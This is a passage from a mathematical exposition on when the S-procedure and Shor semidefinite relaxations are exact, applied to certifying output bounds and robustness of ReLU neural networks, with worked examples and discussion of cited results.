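the inside of a parabola. The graph of the ReLU over the interval lies inside it and touches the parabola at both ends, $(-7,0)$ and $(1,1)$. But the parabola's highest point is at $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac43)$, well above the graph. The bound 4/3 is the height of this region, and every other aggregate's region is at least as high.

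### Claims that need two aggregates

A true claim is out of reach if it needs two constraints separately. The smallest example has one variable. The constraints $x^2\ge 1$ and $x\ge 0$ together imply $x\ge 1$, and $x=2$ satisfies both strictly. Their aggregates are

$$\lambda_1(x^2-1)+\lambda_2x\ \ge\ 0 .$$

If $\lambda_1$ is positive, this holds for all sufficiently negative $x$. If $\lambda_1$ is zero, it holds at $x=0$, so no aggregate implies $x\ge 1$. The best lower bound the S-procedure can prove is 0.

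De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty conjecture that the enlarged image can fail to be convex for three quadratic functions, but give no example. The functions $x-1$, $1-x^2$ and $-x$ from the same example show that it can. Their values at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ are $(0,0,-1)$ and $(-2,0,1)$, with midpoint $(-1,0,0)$. The enlarged image does not contain this midpoint, because no $x$ satisfies $x\le 0$, $x^2\ge 1$ and $x\ge 0$.

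A linear inequality holds on a set exactly when it holds on the set's convex hull, so the hull is enough to bound a linear output. According to *On obtaining the convex hull of quadratic inequalities via aggregations* (Dey, Muñoz and Serrano, 2021), Yildiran proved in 2009 that for two strict quadratic inequalities the hull is the intersection of at most two aggregates, unless it is the whole space. In one of the paper's examples, the constraints $xy>1$ and $x^2+y^2<9$ leave two separate pieces of a disc. Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives $(x-y)^2<7$, and the part of the disc inside this strip is the convex hull.

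Here both aggregates are convex regions, so a further weighted sum proves any linear claim that they imply together. For $x^2>1$ and $x>0$ the hull is $x>1$, again the intersection of two aggregates, but $x^2>1$ consists of two pieces. The proof of $x>1$ has to rule out the left piece, a case distinction that we cannot reproduce by adding inequalities. Yildiran's theorem allows each aggregate to be either convex or a union of two convex pieces, one of which contains the hull.

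Dey and colleagues extend the theorem to three constraints under an additional condition, and they show with an example that a semidefinite relaxation can still be loose in this case. The constraints are

$$x_1^2+x_2^2\le 2,\qquad x_1^2+x_2^2\ge 1,\qquad -x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+6x_1\le 0 ,$$

and the aim is to maximize $x_1$. Adding the first and third constraints gives $2x_2^2+x_3^2+6x_1\le 2$, so $x_1\le\tfrac13$. Adding the second and third gives $-2x_1^2+x_3^2+6x_1+1\le 0$, so $x_1$ is either at most $(3-\sqrt{11})/2\approx-0.158$ or at least 3.158. The first aggregate excludes the second possibility, and the true maximum is −0.158. The Shor relaxation cannot combine the two in this way. It allows $x_1=\tfrac13$ with $X_{11}=2$ and all other second-order entries zero, so the certified bound is 1/3.

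Another of their examples needs infinitely many aggregates. Take the square $-1\le x_1,x_2\le 1$ and remove the open disc of radius 1 around its corner $(1,1)$. On what remains, $x_1+x_2$ is at most 1. Dey and colleagues show that an aggregate that contains the remaining set and passes through a point of the hull's edge on $x_1+x_2=1$, other than an endpoint, touches the edge only there. Any finite number of aggregates therefore leaves some part of the plane beyond the edge uncut. The S-procedure has to make do with one. Half of each of the three constraints adds up to

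$$\tfrac32-x_1-x_2\ \ge\ 0 ,$$

because all the squares cancel, and this is the best bound it can prove. The points with $x_1=x_2=(3\pm\sqrt7)/4$ satisfy the constraints on average, and the average of $x_1+x_2$ is 3/2.

With three constraints, even all aggregates together can fail to describe the convex hull. Dey and colleagues prove that $-x_1+x_2+x_3$ is at most 1.25 when $x_1^2<1$, $x_2^2<1$ and $x_3^2<x_1x_2$. But every aggregate that contains the convex hull also contains the point $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where the same expression equals 1.5.

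### Where a network has one constraint

A network certificate has a single quadratic constraint when the inputs form a ball or an ellipsoid and every neuron is decided, so that the network is affine there. Let the output be $g(x)=w^\top x+\beta$ with $w\neq 0$, on the ball of radius $r$ around $p$. Its maximum is $g(p)+r\|w\|$, and the S-procedure proves this with $\tau=\|w\|/(2r)$:

$$g(p)+r\|w\|-g(x)=\tau\big(r^2-\|x-p\|^2\big)+\tau\left\|x-p-\frac{r}{\|w\|}\,w\right\|^2 .$$

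The S-lemma is more useful for quadratic claims, such as a bound $L$ on how far an output vector $Wx+b$ can move from its value at $p$. This means maximizing the convex function $\|W(x-p)\|^2$, which is a nonconvex problem. With $\tau=L^2/r^2$, the S-procedure needs

$$\frac{L^2}{r^2}\,I-W^\top W\ \succeq\ 0 ,$$

which holds exactly when $L$ is at least $r$ times the largest singular value of $W$. This is the true maximum, as the S-lemma guarantees.

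The guarantee no longer applies once a neuron is undecided. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) encloses the outputs of a one-layer network whose inputs lie in an ellipsoid, but it needs constraints on the activations in addition to the one for the ellipsoid. We can always combine these constraints into one by adding them with fixed weights. The S-lemma then makes the relaxation error zero, but the bound does not improve. For the ReLU on $[-7,1]$, suppose we keep only the parabola from above and discard the original constraints. The abstract value is now 4/3, equal to the certified bound, so the relaxation error of 1/3 has become an abstraction error of 1/3.

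Badly chosen weights make the bound worse. Consider a layer of 100 neurons whose inputs are all known to be 1, and use only the sector constraint $y_i(1-y_i)\ge 0$ for each. Separately, these constraints keep every output between 0 and 1. Added up with equal weights, they become

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(y_i-\tfrac12\right)^2\ \le\ 25 ,$$

a ball of radius 5. It allows $y_1=5.5$ when all the other outputs are ½, because their slack compensates for the violation at the first neuron. For a layer of $N$ neurons, the highest possible value of $y_1$ is $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt N)$. Putting all the weight on the first neuron gives the correct bound $y_1\le 1$, but it leaves $y_2$ without any bound.

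## When several quadratic constraints still lose nothing

A second constraint can defeat the S-procedure even in two variables. Suppose

$$x_1^2-x_2^2\ge 0,\qquad x_1x_2\ge 0 .$$

Then $x_2$ is no larger in size than $x_1$ and never has the opposite sign, so $x_2(x_1-x_2)\ge 0$. To prove this, the S-procedure would need $\tau_1,\tau_2\ge 0$ with

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&-1\end{pmatrix}-\tau_1\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}-\tau_2\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

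The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and a positive semidefinite matrix never has a negative trace. The claim's matrix has trace −1 and both constraint matrices have trace 0, so the left side has trace −1 for any multipliers and cannot be positive semidefinite. The point $(2,1)$ satisfies both constraints strictly, so the failure comes from the second constraint, not from a lack of strict feasibility.

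The claim is the sector bound for a neuron with input $x_1$ and output $x_2$, and the two constraints describe exactly the same wedge. In the opposite direction the S-procedure works:

$$x_1^2-x_2^2=2x_2(x_1-x_2)+(x_1-x_2)^2,\qquad x_1x_2=x_2(x_1-x_2)+x_2^2 .$$

The sector bound is therefore the better description of the wedge, although it admits the same points.

In the Shor relaxation, the counterexample is the average of the signals $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Both constraints average to zero over these two signals, while the claim's function averages to −½. In each lossless case below, we can replace such an average with a single signal that satisfies the constraints and makes the claim's function no larger than its average, at least approximately. For a ReLU network, such a signal does not always exist.

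### Two constraints on complex variables

Some averages can be replaced because they have more free parameters than there are quadratic forms to preserve. Take $k$ quadratic forms with matrices $A_1,\dots,A_k$, and let $X=VV^\top$ be a positive semidefinite matrix of rank $r$, where $V$ has $r$ columns. For a symmetric $r$-by-$r$ matrix $\Delta$, replacing $X$ by $V(I+t\Delta)V^\top$ changes the value of the $i$-th form by $t\,\langle V^\top A_iV,\Delta\rangle$. Since $\Delta$ has $r(r+1)/2$ free entries, some nonzero $\Delta$ leaves all $k$ values unchanged whenever $r(r+1)/2>k$. We can then move $t$ away from 0 until $I+t\Delta$ loses rank. Repeating this lowers the rank until $r(r+1)/2\le k$.

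With one constraint and the claim, $k$ is 2. A rank-two matrix has three free entries, which is more than $k$, so the rank can be reduced to one. This gives another proof of Dines' theorem. With two constraints, $k$ is 3, and the reduction can stop at rank two, as in the example above. Derinkuyu and Pınar attribute the general result to Barvinok. For the network with 310 constraints, adding the claim and the corner entry gives 312 conditions, so the argument guarantees a matrix of rank at most 24, whereas an exact bound requires rank one.

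Complex variables give more freedom because a Hermitian $r$-by-$r$ matrix, the complex counterpart of a symmetric one, has $r^2$ free real numbers. At rank two this is four, more than three, so the S-procedure loses nothing with two constraints under strict feasibility. Fradkov states this result in *Conic S-Procedure and Constrained Dissipativity* and adds that the S-procedure is in general lossy with three or more complex constraints.

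The complex result also covers linear terms. Homogenizing, as in the proof of the S-lemma, creates one extra case, in which we start at a strictly feasible point and move in a direction $z$ without breaking either constraint. Multiplying $z$ by a complex number of length one rotates its phase, and each constraint's cross term is nonnegative for half of all phases. Two closed half-circles always share a point, so some phase makes both cross terms nonnegative. In the real case, we can only choose the sign of $z$, and the two constraints may require opposite signs. Foucart and Liao (2021), in *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces*, estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements under two quadratic constraints and restrict one of their results to complex spaces for this reason.

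Treating a network's real signals as complex numbers to get this guarantee would turn relaxation error into abstraction error without improving any bound. In the opening example, the constraints become $|x_1|^2\ge|x_2|^2$ and $\operatorname{Re}(\bar x_1x_2)\ge 0$, and the signal $(1,i)$ satisfies both. But $\operatorname{Re}(\bar x_1x_2)-|x_2|^2$ equals −1 there, so the claim is no longer true. The complex S-procedure is lossless because fewer claims are true over complex signals. When the matrices are real, the value of each form at a complex signal $a+ib$ is the sum of its values at $a$ and at $b$, so the constraints need to hold only for that sum, not for $a$ and $b$ separately. The guarantee also covers only two constraints, and even one ReLU with its input interval has four.

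### Using a spare dimension

Real variables can manage two constraints if the dimension is high enough. Foucart and Liao state the precise result, which Polyak proved in 1998. Let

$$q_i(x)=x^\top A_ix+\alpha_i,\qquad i=0,1,2,$$

be functions of at least three real variables, without linear terms. Suppose some point satisfies both constraints strictly and some combination $b_1A_1+b_2A_2$ is positive definite, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ may have either sign. Then the S-procedure is lossless.

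The pair $(x_1^2-x_2^2,\;2x_1x_2)$ shows why. On the unit circle it equals $(\cos 2\theta,\sin 2\theta)$, which traces a circle without its interior. With a third variable, $x$ ranges over the unit sphere and $x_1^2+x_2^2$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the pair fills the whole disc. Derinkuyu and Pınar cite Brickman's 1961 theorem that any two quadratic forms have a convex image on the unit sphere in three or more dimensions. A change of variables turns the positive definite combination into the squared length. The image of all three forms is then the cone over one of Brickman's convex sets, so it is convex too.

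The opening example has only two variables. Adding an unused third variable would not help, because the example's two constraint matrices have trace 0, so no combination of them is positive definite.

Polyak's theorem does apply to one very small network problem. Let the inputs form a ball of radius $r$ around the origin, in at least two dimensions, and keep only the sector bound for a single neuron without bias:

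$$r^2-\|x\|^2\ge 0,\qquad y(w^\top x-y)\ge 0 .$$

Any claim without a linear term, such as $y^2\le d^2$, is then within reach. For $d=r\|w\|$ the proof is

$$r^2\|w\|^2-y^2=\|w\|^2\big(r^2-\|x\|^2\big)+2y(w^\top x-y)+(y-w^\top x)^2+\big(\|w\|^2\|x\|^2-(w^\top x)^2\big),$$

where the last bracket is nonnegative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An actual ReLU attains this bound. A second neuron adds a third constraint, though, and biases, off-centre inputs and the condition $y\ge 0$ all bring linear terms, so the theorem goes no further.

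Spare dimensions help with more than two constraints if the constraints are simple enough. Suppose the quadratic part of every function is a multiple of the squared length:

$$q_i(v)=a_i\|v\|^2+2b_i^\top v+c_i .$$

The averaged values of the quadratics then depend only on the signals' mean $\bar v$ and mean squared length $s$, which is at least $\|\bar v\|^2$. With more variables than constraints, some direction $u$ is perpendicular to $b_1,\dots,b_m$. Moving from $\bar v$ in either direction along $u$ reaches a point with squared length $s$. Both points give every constraint its averaged value, and we choose the one with the smaller $q_0$. Under strict feasibility, the S-procedure therefore loses nothing for, for example, a region that two spheres cut out of three-dimensional space.

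Wang and Kılınç-Karzan developed this idea into more general exactness conditions, some of which depend on how often the same block repeats in all the matrices. In a network, every neuron output $y_i$ has its own equation $y_i(z_i-y_i)=0$, where $z_i$ is the neuron's input, so no block repeats. Burer and Ye proved that random quadratic programs have exact relaxations with high probability when the variables far outnumber the constraints. The network with 310 constraints has only 110 variables, and adding neurons does not improve this ratio, since each one adds one variable and three constraints. Trained networks are also not random quadratic programs.

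### Convex problems

The S-procedure is lossless for any number of constraints if $q_0$ is convex, every constraint function $q_i$ is concave, and some point satisfies all the constraints strictly. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty recover this classical result from their geometric criterion. Under these conditions, signals that satisfy the constraints on average can be replaced by their mean. Each concave $q_i$ is at least as large at the mean as its average over the signals, so the mean satisfies every constraint, and the convex $q_0$ is at most as large at the mean as its average.

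Most constraints of a ReLU network pass this test. The interval constraints are concave, and $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge z$ are linear. The exception is $y(z-y)=0$, because the matrix of $y(z-y)$ has eigenvalues of about 0.21 and −1.21, which makes the function neither convex nor concave. The mean of two signals that a ReLU can produce may violate this equation.

Some claims can be proved without this equation. Suppose we want a lower bound on the output, and all weights after the first layer, including the output weights, are nonnegative. The first-layer weights and all biases may have any sign. If we keep only $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge z$, each neuron's output can be larger than its true value but never smaller, and an increase cannot lower the final output because the later weights are nonnegative. The smallest output under these constraints is therefore the network's true minimum. The problem is convex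 and strictly feasible, so the S-procedure finds that minimum exactly.

For example, take

$$f(x)=\max(0,x+1)+\max(0,1-2x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1 .$$

With $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two neurons,

$$y_1+y_2-\tfrac32=(y_1-x-1)+\tfrac12(y_2-1+2x)+\tfrac12y_2 ,$$

so the output is at least 1.5, which the network reaches at $x=\tfrac12$. Interval arithmetic gives only 0, because each neuron can be zero separately. Upper bounds on the same network would mean maximizing a convex function, and there the ReLU equation becomes indispensable.

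### Signals over infinite time

In control theory, the constraints often hold for totals over time. Let $v(t)$ be a signal on $[0,\infty)$ with finite total energy $\int\|v(t)\|^2dt$, and consider functions such as

$$q_i(v)=\int_0^\infty v(t)^\top A_i\,v(t)\,dt .$$

Megretski and Treil proved that the S-procedure is lossless for any number of such constraints under three conditions, which Derinkuyu and Pınar state. The allowed signals must form a linear subspace that contains every delayed version of its members, where a delayed signal is zero until it starts. The quadratic forms must be continuous and must not change when a signal is delayed. Some allowed signal must satisfy all the constraints strictly.

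To replace an average of two signals $f$ and $g$ with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, we play them one after the other. Let $g^T$ be $g$ delayed by $T$. Then

$$q_i\big(\sqrt\lambda\,f+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,g^T\big)=\lambda\,q_i(f)+(1-\lambda)\,q_i(g)+2\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\int_T^\infty f(t)^\top A_i\,g(t-T)\,dt .$$

The last integral involves only the part of $f$ after time $T$, whose energy tends to zero as $T$ grows. The combined signal's values for all the constraints and the claim therefore come arbitrarily close to the average simultaneously. The closure of the image is convex, and a separating plane provides the multipliers. Fradkov describes Yakubovich's generalization, the S-system, which allows delays to be replaced by any sequence of operators that makes a signal nearly perpendicular to every fixed signal without changing the quadratic forms in the limit.

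The claim in the opening example is false for integrals, for the same reason as with complex numbers. If the signal is $(1,0)$ for one second and then $(0,1)$ for one second, the integrals of $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are both 0, but the integral of $x_2(x_1-x_2)$ is −1. Because the claim is false, nothing is lost when no multipliers exist to prove it.

Fradkov extends the theorem to constraints that require a whole matrix of integrals to be positive semidefinite, with a positive semidefinite matrix as the multiplier. One application concerns a controllable linear system with state $x$ that starts at rest. The condition

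$$\int_0^\infty\dot x\,\dot x^\top dt\ \preceq\ \varpi^2\int_0^\infty x\,x^\top dt$$

restricts the system to slow motions. Fradkov shows that an integral inequality holds for all these motions exactly when a matching inequality holds at every frequency up to $\varpi$. In many control problems, engineers care only about such a range of frequencies.

The theorem of Megretski and Treil can apply to a neural network used as a controller in a feedback loop. If $y(z-y)\ge 0$ holds for a neuron at every moment, its integral over time is also nonnegative, and combining the integral constraints of many neurons adds no relaxation error. The signals must decay to zero, so the constraints must be written around an equilibrium without constant terms. The integral constraint is also weaker than the pointwise one, because a signal may satisfy $\int y(z-y)\,dt\ge 0$ while violating the sector bound for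 a few seconds. The theorem does not remove this abstraction error.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a static network, because one input produces one vector and there is no later time for a second signal. For the ReLU on $[-7,1]$, the relaxation's average output of 4/3 would be achievable if the input varied in time and only the time average of $(x+7)(1-x)$ had to be nonnegative. The input could then spend 5/9 of its time at −3 and 4/9 at 3. But a certificate for the static network has to exclude the input 3, because it lies outside the interval.

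### Splitting into allowed signals

Iwasaki, Meinsma and Fu based a definition on the replacement of averages. In their generalized S-procedure, the constraint matrices form a convex cone, which is lossless if every positive semidefinite $H$ that satisfies the constraints is a sum of rank-one terms $\zeta\zeta^*$ (where $*$ denotes the conjugate transpose) that each satisfy them. A claim that fails for $H$ must then fail for one of the terms. The matrix-splitting proof of the S-lemma establishes this property for one constraint. The frequency ranges in Fradkov's application are an important example with infinitely many constraints.

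Checking whether a network meets this definition is about as hard as the original question, because the definition covers every matrix the relaxation allows. Showing that it fails takes only one such matrix that is not a sum of allowed signals. The optimal matrix for the ReLU on $[-7,1]$ is an example, because its average output is above 1, which is impossible for a sum of allowed signals.

### Diagonal constraints and signs

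Conditions on the signs of matrix entries are much easier to check. The simplest case has no products of different variables at all. If every function is a weighted sum of squares,

$$q_i(w)=\sum_ja_{ij}w_j^2 ,$$

it is linear in the nonnegative numbers $s_j=w_j^2$, and Farkas' lemma provides the multipliers. Derinkuyu and Pınar cite an earlier theorem of Fradkov's that covers any forms whose matrices commute, since an orthogonal change of variables makes such matrices diagonal at the same time.

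Kim and Kojima found that products and linear terms cause no loss if their coefficients have the right signs. In the convention used here, the enlarged matrices of the constraints must have nonnegative off-diagonal entries, and the enlarged matrix of the claim must have nonpositive ones. Given any matrix $X$ that the Shor relaxation allows, set $v_j=\sqrt{X_{jj}}$. Then $v_j^2=X_{jj}$, and $v_iv_j=\sqrt{X_{ii}X_{jj}}\ge X_{ij}$ because $X$ is positive semidefinite. Replacing $X$ with $vv^T$ therefore does not decrease any constraint function or increase the claim's function. The relaxation is thus exact for any number of constraints, and strict feasibility guarantees that multipliers exist.

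Changing the sign of a variable may bring a problem into this form. Chancelier and De Lara (2026), in *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure*, build a new sufficient condition on this idea. They take diagonal constraints without linear terms and a quadratic function $w^\top\Lambda w+\delta^\top w$ to be minimized. This function has block-signed form if there are signs $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ with

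$$\varepsilon_i\delta_i\le 0\ \text{ for all }i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\Lambda_{ij}\le 0\ \text{ for all }i\ne j .$$

The minimization then becomes a convex problem in $s_j=w_j^2$, with the objective

$$\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}s_i-\sum_{i\ne j}|\Lambda_{ij}|\sqrt{s_is_j}-\sum_i|\delta_i|\sqrt{s_i} .$$

They also prove a converse. If we fix the squares and minimize over the signs, the result is a convex function of the squares only if the objective has block-signed form. To find suitable signs, their algorithm walks through the graph of nonzero entries until it has assigned every sign or found a conflict. This takes time proportional to the total number of variables and nonzero entries.

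For ordinary quadratic constraints, replacing each $w_i$ by $\varepsilon_iw_i$ turns Chancelier and De Lara's condition into Kim and Kojima's, although Chancelier and De Lara present it as going beyond earlier results, which required the objective to be diagonal too. Their theorem does go further in allowing any convex function of the squares to be added to the objective.

Their proposition on the S-procedure itself omits the sign condition and is false as stated. It assumes diagonal constraints with an invertible matrix of coefficients and allows any quadratic form as the claim. Consider

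$$x_1^2-x_2^2\ge 0,\qquad x_1^2-x_3^2\ge 0,\qquad x_1^2\ge 0,$$

which meet these assumptions and hold strictly at $(1,0,0)$. They imply $(x_1+x_2)(x_1+x_3)\ge 0$, because neither factor can have the sign opposite to that of $x_1$. Now add up the values of each function at the two points $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$. The constraints give 0, 0 and 1, but the claim gives $\tfrac14-\tfrac34=-\tfrac12$, so no multipliers can exist. The three products in the claim all have positive coefficients, and no choice of three signs makes every pair opposite. The proof seems to fail at an equivalence that tests the S-procedure's inequality only at points satisfying the constraints, where zero multipliers always work. Adding the sign condition and strict feasibility repairs the result.

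### ReLU networks and the sign test

A ReLU equation contains the product of the neuron's input and output, so it is not diagonal as written. In the variable $t=2y-z$, which equals $|z|$ for an actual ReLU, it becomes

$$4y(z-y)=z^2-t^2 .$$

For a hidden layer with one input $x$, no biases and the interval $[-r,r]$, the constraints are $r^2-x^2\ge 0$ and $w_i^2x^2-t_i^2\ge 0$. These are diagonal, and an output $\sum_ic_iy_i=\tfrac12\sum_ic_i(w_ix+t_i)$ contains no products of variables, so the condition of Chancelier and De Lara holds. If all $c_i$ are nonnegative, the output is largest under these constraints when $t_i=|w_ix|$, as in the real network, so the S-procedure's bound equals the true maximum. This is why the bounds on $[-1,1]$ are exact for the single ReLU and the absolute-value network.

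On $[-7,1]$, the input constraint is $7-6x-x^2\ge 0$. Shifting $x$ by 3 removes the constraint's linear term but introduces one into the ReLU equation. With several inputs, $z^2$ contains products of inputs. If one neuron computes $x_1+x_2$ and another $x_1-x_2$, the $x_1x_2$ terms in their squares have opposite signs, and changing the signs of variables cannot make them match.

The same conflict appears in the weights. For a layer of ten neurons with ten inputs, the products $y_ix_j$ pass the sign test only if we can assign a sign to each row and each column so that every weight's sign is the product of its row's sign and its column's sign. Only $2^{19}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible sign patterns for the 100 weights have this structure, and it would be very surprising if a trained layer had it by chance.

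Networks whose weights are nonnegative by design do have it. Suppose the biases and output coefficients are nonnegative too, and the midpoint of every input interval is at least 0. For an upper bound on the output, keep the constraints

$$(x_j-l_j)(u_j-x_j)\ge 0,\qquad y_i\ge 0,\qquad y_i(z_i-y_i)\ge 0 .$$

We leave out $y_i\ge z_i$, in which the weights appear with a minus sign, and the reverse inequality $y_i(z_i-y_i)\le 0$. The remaining constraints all have the signs that Kim and Kojima require. They still keep $y_i$ between 0 and $\max(0,z_i)$, so the largest output they allow is the network's true maximum, at any depth. Restoring the omitted constraints can only tighten the bound, so it stays exact.

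This result follows directly from monotonicity. When all weights are nonnegative, raising an input never lowers the output, so the maximum over a box is $f(u)$, the output at the upper corner, which one run of the network computes. For a ball around a point $p$ with nonnegative coordinates, we also use the fact that replacing each coordinate of an input by its absolute value does not move the input farther from $p$ or lower the output. We may therefore assume that the worst input has nonnegative coordinates, where every neuron is active and the network is affine. The maximum is then given by the formula for the maximum of an affine function over a ball.

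The sign test covers fewer cases than monotonicity. A classifier with nonnegative weights usually fails it, because a margin subtracts one class score from another and so has output coefficients of both signs. Monotonicity still bounds each score separately, but the resulting bound on the margin may be loose. Negative biases and midpoints also violate the sign conditions. A ReLU with weight 1, bias −3 and inputs between −4 and 4 is the $[-7,1]$ example in shifted coordinates. Monotonicity gives its maximum, 1, from a single evaluation at the input 4, while the S-procedure with the three ReLU conditions proves only an upper bound of 4/3.

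## What neuron-wise constraints do to exactness: one neuron, one layer, many layers

Adding a valid quadratic constraint never worsens the certified bound, because its multiplier can always be set to zero. Still, the S-procedure bound is often further from the exact value on large networks than on small ones. A new neuron adds a variable as well as constraints, and the extra freedom in that variable may loosen the Shor relaxation.

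Take $n$ ReLU neurons with separate inputs, each between −7 and 1, and let the output be $y_1+\dots+y_n$. The true maximum is $n$. With the three exact conditions per neuron, the certified bound for one neuron is 4/3, and adding $n$ copies of its proof gives $4n/3$. No smaller bound can be certified from these constraints. To see this, set every neuron to $(x_i,y_i)=(-3,0)$ with weight 5/9 and to $(3,3)$ with weight 4/9. This weighted mixture satisfies all the constraints on average, and its average output is $4n/3$.

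The absolute loss is therefore $n/3$, while the ratio stays at 4/3. Which of these matters depends on the claim. The output is at most $n+2$ for every $n$, but the S-procedure proves this only for $n \le 6$. If the last layer averaged the neurons instead of adding them, the loss would be 1/3 at any width.

As with one neuron, the surplus in each interval constraint at −3 offsets the violation at 3. Constraints that describe only the activations, including those of Fazlyab and colleagues for pairs of neurons, cannot exclude this solution, because the network produces both signals for inputs outside the box.

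For neurons that do not interact, neuron-wise constraints that use the input range can remove the loss. Interval arithmetic shows that each $y_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y_i(1-y_i)\ge 0$. Averaging this inequality, with a bar denoting the average, gives $\overline{y_i^2}\le\overline{y_i}$. Since $\overline{y_i}^{\,2}\le\overline{y_i^2}$, we get $\overline{y_i}\le 1$, and the certified bound drops to $n$.

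### Two neurons that share their inputs

Raghunathan and colleagues compare relaxations on the small network

$$y_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2),$$

with the output $y_1+y_2$. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The largest output is 2.

A linear program encloses each ReLU in the triangle between its graph and the line segment joining the graph's endpoints. For a single neuron, this is tighter than the Shor relaxation, and on $[-7,1]$ it gives the exact maximum. Here it gives only the bound $y_1+y_2\le 3$, because once the inputs are fixed, the constraints on each output don't depend on the other.

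The S-procedure gives a tighter bound. Let $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$ be the neurons' inputs, and let $t_i=2y_i-z_i$, which equals $|z_i|$ for an actual ReLU. The output is $x_1+\tfrac12(t_1+t_2)$. Under the ReLU equations, the average of $t_1^2+t_2^2$ equals the average of $z_1^2+z_2^2=2(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which is at most 4. The average of $t_1+t_2$ is therefore at most $2\sqrt2$, and the output is at most $1+\sqrt2\approx 2.41$.

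The relaxation reaches this value with the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each with weight ½, and $t_1=t_2=\sqrt2$ at both. No further neuron-wise constraint can lower it. For the first neuron, the averages of $z_1$, $y_1$, $z_1^2$, $z_1y_1$ and $y_1^2$ match those of a real ReLU whose input is $\sqrt2$ about 85% of the time and $-\sqrt2$ otherwise. Both values are in the neuron's range $[-2,2]$, so every valid quadratic constraint on $(z_1,y_1)$ holds on average. The same is true of the second neuron, and the constraint for this pair of neurons also holds. The remaining loss of 0.41 comes from the neurons' shared inputs, which no neuron-wise constraint describes.

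The Shor relaxation's advantage over linear programming grows with the size of the layer. For a layer with $d$ inputs between −1 and 1 and $m$ neurons with random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear program's bound on the sum of the outputs is at least $md/2$. The Shor relaxation's bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. If $m=d$, the linear program's bound is then larger by a factor of at least order $\sqrt d$.

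### What the rank of a solution can tell

The rank-reduction argument for several constraints leads to the Barvinok–Pataki bound. If the Shor relaxation has an optimal solution, then it has one whose rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}2\ \le\ \text{number of constraints},$$

where the condition that the corner entry equals 1 counts as a constraint. The objective does not count. At an optimum, a change that keeps all constraint values fixed and can go in either direction must leave the objective unchanged, or one of the two directions would improve it. Inequalities that hold strictly at the reduced solution do not count either.

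Each neuron adds constraints, so the rank that the bound permits grows roughly with the square root of their number. But we can infer little about the size of the loss from the bound. In the example with $n$ separate neurons, the interval constraints and the ReLU equations hold with equality, so there are $2n+1$ constraints including the corner entry. For $n=100$ the bound allows rank 19. The solution above uses two signals and has rank two for every $n$, yet the loss grows in proportion to $n$. A large number of constraints also doesn't imply that there is any loss. The digit classifier of Ebihara and colleagues had 26 undecided ReLUs and many redundant constraints, but still had a rank-one solution.

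If a semidefinite program has more than one optimal solution, an interior-point method, the standard type of solver, converges to an optimal solution with the highest possible rank. For the 100 separate neurons, that rank is 101, because each neuron can switch between its two signals independently. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, therefore calls a relaxation tight only if its rank-one solution is unique, which is stricter than requiring the correct optimal value.

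### One neuron and a hyperbola

Zhang's exactness results concern a modified version of the attack problem. The usual question is how small a change to the input $\hat x$ can make a wrong class catch up with the right one. In output space, the wrong class wins on one side of a plane. Zhang replaces this half-space by a ball of radius $\rho$ around a target $\hat y$:

$$\text{minimize }\|x-\hat x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-\hat y\|\le\rho .$$

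He calls this the least-squares restriction. If the ball lies inside the half-space, the nearest input that reaches it is a successful attack, but there may be a closer one. An exact solution therefore gives an upper bound on the robustness margin, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. The two problems agree only in the limit, as $\rho$ grows and the ball fills the half-space.

For a single neuron, the problem is to find the $x$ closest to $\hat x$ with $|\max(0,x)-\hat y|\le\rho$. If $\hat y>\rho$ and $\hat x<\hat y-\rho$, the output must be at least $\hat y-\rho$, so the closest such $x$ is $\hat y-\rho$.

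The Shor relaxation again replaces $x$, $y$ and 1 by the vectors $\vec x$, $\vec y$ and $\vec e$. Zhang writes the ReLU equation as the inequality $y(x-y)\ge 0$, so $\vec y$ may lie anywhere in the ball with diameter from the origin to $\vec x$, not just on its surface. The linear conditions $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x$ leave only a spherical cap of this ball. The cap has to come within $\rho$ of the target $\hat y\vec e$. Measuring the distance from the target to the round side of the cap gives

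$$\Big\|\hat y\vec e-\tfrac12\vec x\Big\|-\Big\|\tfrac12\vec x\Big\|\le\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\vec x-2\hat y\vec e\|-\|\vec x\|\le 2\rho .$$

A hyperbola is the set of points whose distances to two foci differ by a constant. Here the foci are the origin and $2\hat y\vec e$. Solving the relaxation means moving $\hat x\vec e$ as little as possible to get it out of the region enclosed by the branch around the origin. The tip of that branch, $(\hat y-\rho)\vec e$, is the true answer.

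The tip is the closest exit only if the starting point is near enough. The branch has radius of curvature $(\hat y^2-\rho^2)/\rho$ at its tip, and from farther away than this, a point on the side of the branch is closer. So the relaxation is exact when

$$\hat y-\rho-\hat x<\frac{\hat y^2-\rho^2}{\rho},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \rho<\frac{\hat y^2}{\hat y-\hat x}.$$

Zhang proves this condition with the S-lemma, since the problem is now to minimize a quadratic distance under essentially one quadratic constraint. His full theorem for one neuron states that the relaxation is tight if and only if

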